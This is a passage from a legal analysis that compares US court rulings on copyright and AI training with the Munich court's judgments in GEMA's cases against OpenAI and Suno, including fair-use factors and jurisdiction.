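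At an earlier stage of the case, in November 2023, Chhabria dismissed as nonsensical the claim that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. Whether a model is an adaptation of a book is a separate question from whether it contains a copy of one. Developers can cite his ruling in disputes over model weights, but the authors had not shown him a model reproducing their work.

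Much of Chhabria's 2025 opinion is more favorable to authors than the result. He thought unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books, songs and articles even if it copies no sentences, a theory lawyers call market dilution. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely argued this theory and had no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria also criticized Alsup for comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, since no schoolchild can produce countless competing works.

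Both decisions depend on the evidence in the particular case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out. The two judges agreed that training is highly transformative and that authors cannot count lost training-licence fees as market harm. Their disagreements, about piracy and about competition from generated works, would matter a great deal to a songwriter.

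### Thomson Reuters v Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, in an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each judgment. Ross was a start-up that wanted to build a rival search engine.

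Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, rated from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. Ross trained its software on the memos to teach it which passages answer which questions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, held in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not protect it.

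The appeals court agreed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

Ross's software returned only passages from judgments, which are free of copyright. It generated no text and never displayed a headnote. The court did not need to decide whether the software's weights contained the headnotes, because the writers had copied the headnotes into the memos before training began. Thomson Reuters therefore won without the kind of evidence that GEMA needed.

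Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' organisation, argues that the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants. That is fair where a company trains a product to replace the source it copied, but less obvious for a general chatbot, whose developer is not trying to supply a substitute for any particular book. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to protecting the headnotes at all, citing the rule that copyright does not cover wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, New York or Massachusetts, where the main cases on generative AI are pending.

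### The lyrics case: Concord v Anthropic

Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in October 2023, more than a year before GEMA sued OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) reports that the songs include ones performed by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. The publishers' complaint said that Claude recited lyrics on request, and that it gave lines from Don McLean's "American Pie" to a user who asked for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly. GEMA had no example like the second, which is damaging because the user had not asked for an existing song.

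In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics while the case was pending. Two months later, Judge Eumi Lee declined to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics during that time because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not compensate for.

Both sides have now asked Judge Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks such lawsuits, the publishers want a ruling that both the training and Claude's answers infringed copyright in 499 songs. Anthropic replied that training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports. American courts generally hold a company directly liable only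 for copying it causes itself. OpenAI made much the same argument about users in Munich and lost.

The parties also disagree about why Anthropic copied the lyrics. The company says it has no particular need for them. The publishers argue that this defeats its defence, because there is little justification for copying a work one doesn't need, and that Claude's answers show the real reason. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports the company's answer that lyrics were a by-product of collecting everything. This is plausible for a general model, but hard to reconcile with any claim that removing a few hundred named songs would have damaged the product.

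At oral argument on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee appeared open to the view that training was fair use and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a further hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

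Her remark about mash-ups shows how differently the two systems can treat the same answer. In Munich, one recognizable chorus made a text infringing, no matter how many invented lines surrounded it. An American judge who finds the chorus in a mash-up can also ask whether the new text has a different purpose and whether anyone would use it in place of the song.

The publishers have also sued Anthropic, and this time its chief executive, over more than 20,000 other songs. They want $3 billion, or $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. A federal judge in California dismissed their claims on 4 November 2026 but allowed them to amend the complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

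### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces its largest copyright dispute before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued the company in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued that December. In April 2025 the federal courts brought a dozen such cases together. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of works at 10.8 million.

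Of the American cases, The New York Times's suit against OpenAI could most directly raise the question of whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on, because it involves GPT-4, one of the two models in GEMA's case. The newspaper filed many examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word, and asked for the destruction of models that incorporate them. Its testers had typically given the model the opening of an article to continue. GEMA's lawyers gave little more than a song's title, so their examples are better evidence that the model had memorized the text, though they had far fewer of them.

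A 2015 decision on Google Books by the appeals court in New York binds Stein. Google had scanned millions of complete books without permission so that people could search them, and it was undisputed that its servers held full copies. The court held this fair because users saw only short snippets. OpenAI can therefore still win in New York if it loses the argument over whether its model's weights contain copies, provided it can show that the public hardly ever sees the text. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in its brief to Stein that the Google case differs from this one and that the Warhol decision has weakened it.

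*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) takes OpenAI's side on most points. Sag wants judges to decide whether training is transformative by looking at what a model produces "under realistic conditions". That would discount extraction with specialist prompts, but asking for the words of a famous song is a very realistic prompt. Sag also argues that nobody can license content on the scale of the internet and that market dilution is too speculative. The Copyright Alliance replies that companies already buy training licences. Both claims about licensing can be right, because large publishers may be able to sell licences even if no market reaches every author whose work is on the web.

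### Different law or different evidence?

The table applies the two questions that decided Munich to each case.

| Case | Did the model reproduce the claimant's works? | Are the weights a copy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v Anthropic | Assumed capable of it, but no claim that users saw any | Assumed, not decided | Training fair, pirated library not |
| Kadrey v Meta | About 50 words at most | Not an adaptation; copying not decided | Training fair on this evidence |
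| Thomson Reuters v Ross | No, it returned only judgments | Not in dispute | Not fair |
| Concord v Anthropic | Publishers rely on recited lyrics | Not decided | Pending |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI | Newspaper relies on recited articles | Not decided | Pending |
| GEMA v OpenAI | Yes, in reply to simple questions | Yes | Infringement |

*Kadrey* conflicts with the Munich ruling much less than it seems to, because the two legal systems would reach a similar result through different rules. If Kadrey had sued in Munich with the same evidence, he could hardly have proved that Llama contained *Sandman Slim*, so his claim about the weights would have failed there too. The Munich judges also accept that a developer may analyse books to extract patterns.

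*Bartz* conflicts with the Munich ruling on the law. Alsup found the training fair even assuming that the models had memorized the books, whereas the Munich court held that memorization ruled out every exception. The conflict is limited because the evidence also differed. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, GEMA showed that ChatGPT gave users the lyrics in response to ordinary questions. An American judge with that evidence might well hold that the training was fair use but the answers were not, in which case OpenAI would need a better filter but would not have to replace the model.

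The rightholder won in *Ross*, as in Munich, but for reasons that had almost nothing to do with memorization. A claimant who can prove direct competition may do better in Philadelphia than in Munich, where competition does not establish that a work was copied.

None of these rulings rejects the idea that a model's weights can be a copy. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took a position close to the Munich court's, that weights can raise a reproduction issue if the model has memorized substantial protected expression. The Office's view does not bind judges. In August 2024, a California judge let a group of artists proceed with their claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion itself contains their works, but he decided only that the claim was plausible.

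### Why Munich applied American law to Suno

German judges had to consider fair use in GEMA's claim over Suno's training. They had to apply American law because the EU's rules on cross-border disputes subject a copyright claim to the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. GEMA sought protection for the United States, where Suno had copied and processed the recordings. Neither side disputed the choice of law.

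The judges rejected the defence. LG München I (2026) banned Suno from copying the six pieces in the United States to train a music generator, and ordered it to disclose that use as well. The parties had argued over each factor:

| Factor | GEMA | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model produces copies of the originals and nothing new | It extracts information about style and structure, which is highly transformative |
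| Nature of the work | The music is very creative, and Suno exploited exactly that | The music was already published |
| Amount | Whole works reach the public through the generated songs | The copying was no more than the purpose required |
| Market | Generated songs compete directly with the composers | A lost licence fee does not count, and nobody has shown that listeners switched |

In *Ross*, Judge Bibas found that two of the four fair-use factors, the nature of the work and the amount used, favored the start-up, but he rejected its defense because of the other two.

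On the purpose of the use, Suno relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which it called the only two American decisions on generative models. Both judges considered such training highly transformative, which supports Suno's position. But neither had evidence of a model producing a recognizable version of a claimant's work, whereas GEMA filed six recordings. Suno answered that GEMA had requested those recordings itself, so they could not infringe. The appeals ruling in *Ross* came two months after the Munich judgment and gives GEMA a further argument, because people listen to both the original music and Suno's output for entertainment.

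The nature of the work is the fair use factor that GEMA would win most easily. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both counted it in the authors' favour but gave it little weight.

The amount used depends on whether a court counts what was copied or what reached the public. Suno copied complete recordings and said this was necessary because a model cannot learn from fragments how a song develops over several minutes. The California judges accepted the copying of whole books for a similar reason. Bibas looked instead at how much reached the public, which in Ross's case was nothing. GEMA's argument follows his approach, and its recordings make that argument much stronger than it would be for most of the millions of songs in Suno's training data.

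An American court would probably have wanted more evidence of market harm. GEMA argued that Suno had to prove there was no harm, while Suno argued that the burden was GEMA's. In the United States the defendant carries the burden for fair use as a whole, but the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they had produced so little evidence of market harm. Chhabria's theory of market dilution suits music well, since a Suno subscriber can generate 500 songs a month for $10. The theory would also apply to songs that Suno's model had never memorized.

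The result is therefore defensible under American law for these six pieces, but the ban on training goes further than American rulings on generative models have. A judge who followed Alsup could forbid the infringing songs and still allow the training.

Suno also argued that GEMA could not get an injunction even if it won. American courts grant a permanent injunction only if the claimant shows that the harm is irreparable, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an injunction. Suno added that American law provides no separate right to disclosure, only the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit. The Munich court granted both an injunction and disclosure.

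### Should a German court decide this?

Suno's main objection, that the training had no connection with Germany, failed because of the special rule for collecting societies. Suno also tried several narrower arguments:

- It said that courts must read exceptions to a defendant's right to be sued at home narrowly. The judges replied that the cases it cited only stop a court from adding claims of another kind, such as contract claims, to a claim for a wrongful act. All of GEMA's claims were for wrongful acts.
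- It said that copyright is territorial, so each country should judge infringements on its own soil. The judges replied that this principle determines which law applies, not which court may apply it.
- It said that only the Harry Fox Agency, an American licensing body with which GEMA has a reciprocal contract, could enforce the American rights. GEMA answered that the contract was not exclusive and did not cover online rights.

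The judges also thought it efficient to hear closely related claims together. They cited the legal scholar Tobias Lutzi on the special position of collecting societies, which are closely regulated by law and exist only to manage other people's rights. In their view, this special position prevents the rule from opening German courts to every foreign copyright dispute.

These replies are reasonable on jurisdiction, and German courts routinely apply foreign law. But fair use is unusually hard for them to apply because it depends so heavily on facts about markets. American litigants can force each other to hand over internal documents and can question each other's witnesses for months before a judge rules, while German procedure gives a claimant far less access to the other side's files. This limited access probably hurt GEMA as much as Suno, since Suno holds the data on what its customers listen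 to.

Mistakes would also be harder to correct than in an American court. The Munich Higher Regional Court can review the reading of fair use, but the Federal Court of Justice generally does not check whether a lower court has understood foreign law correctly. If Suno appeals, American law may also change before the appeal is decided. Record companies are suing Suno in Massachusetts, first over 560 recordings and now, in a second suit, over some 60,000 more. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Suno asked to pause the second suit until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first.

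A German court has to apply American law as American courts apply it. If the Massachusetts judge rules that the same training was fair use, the Munich appeal judges would need a good reason to keep forbidding it. They might have one, because the record companies own recordings while GEMA is suing over compositions, and the evidence of copying may differ from song to song. If the judge rules that it wasn't fair use, Suno would lose most of its argument that the Munich court misunderstood American law.
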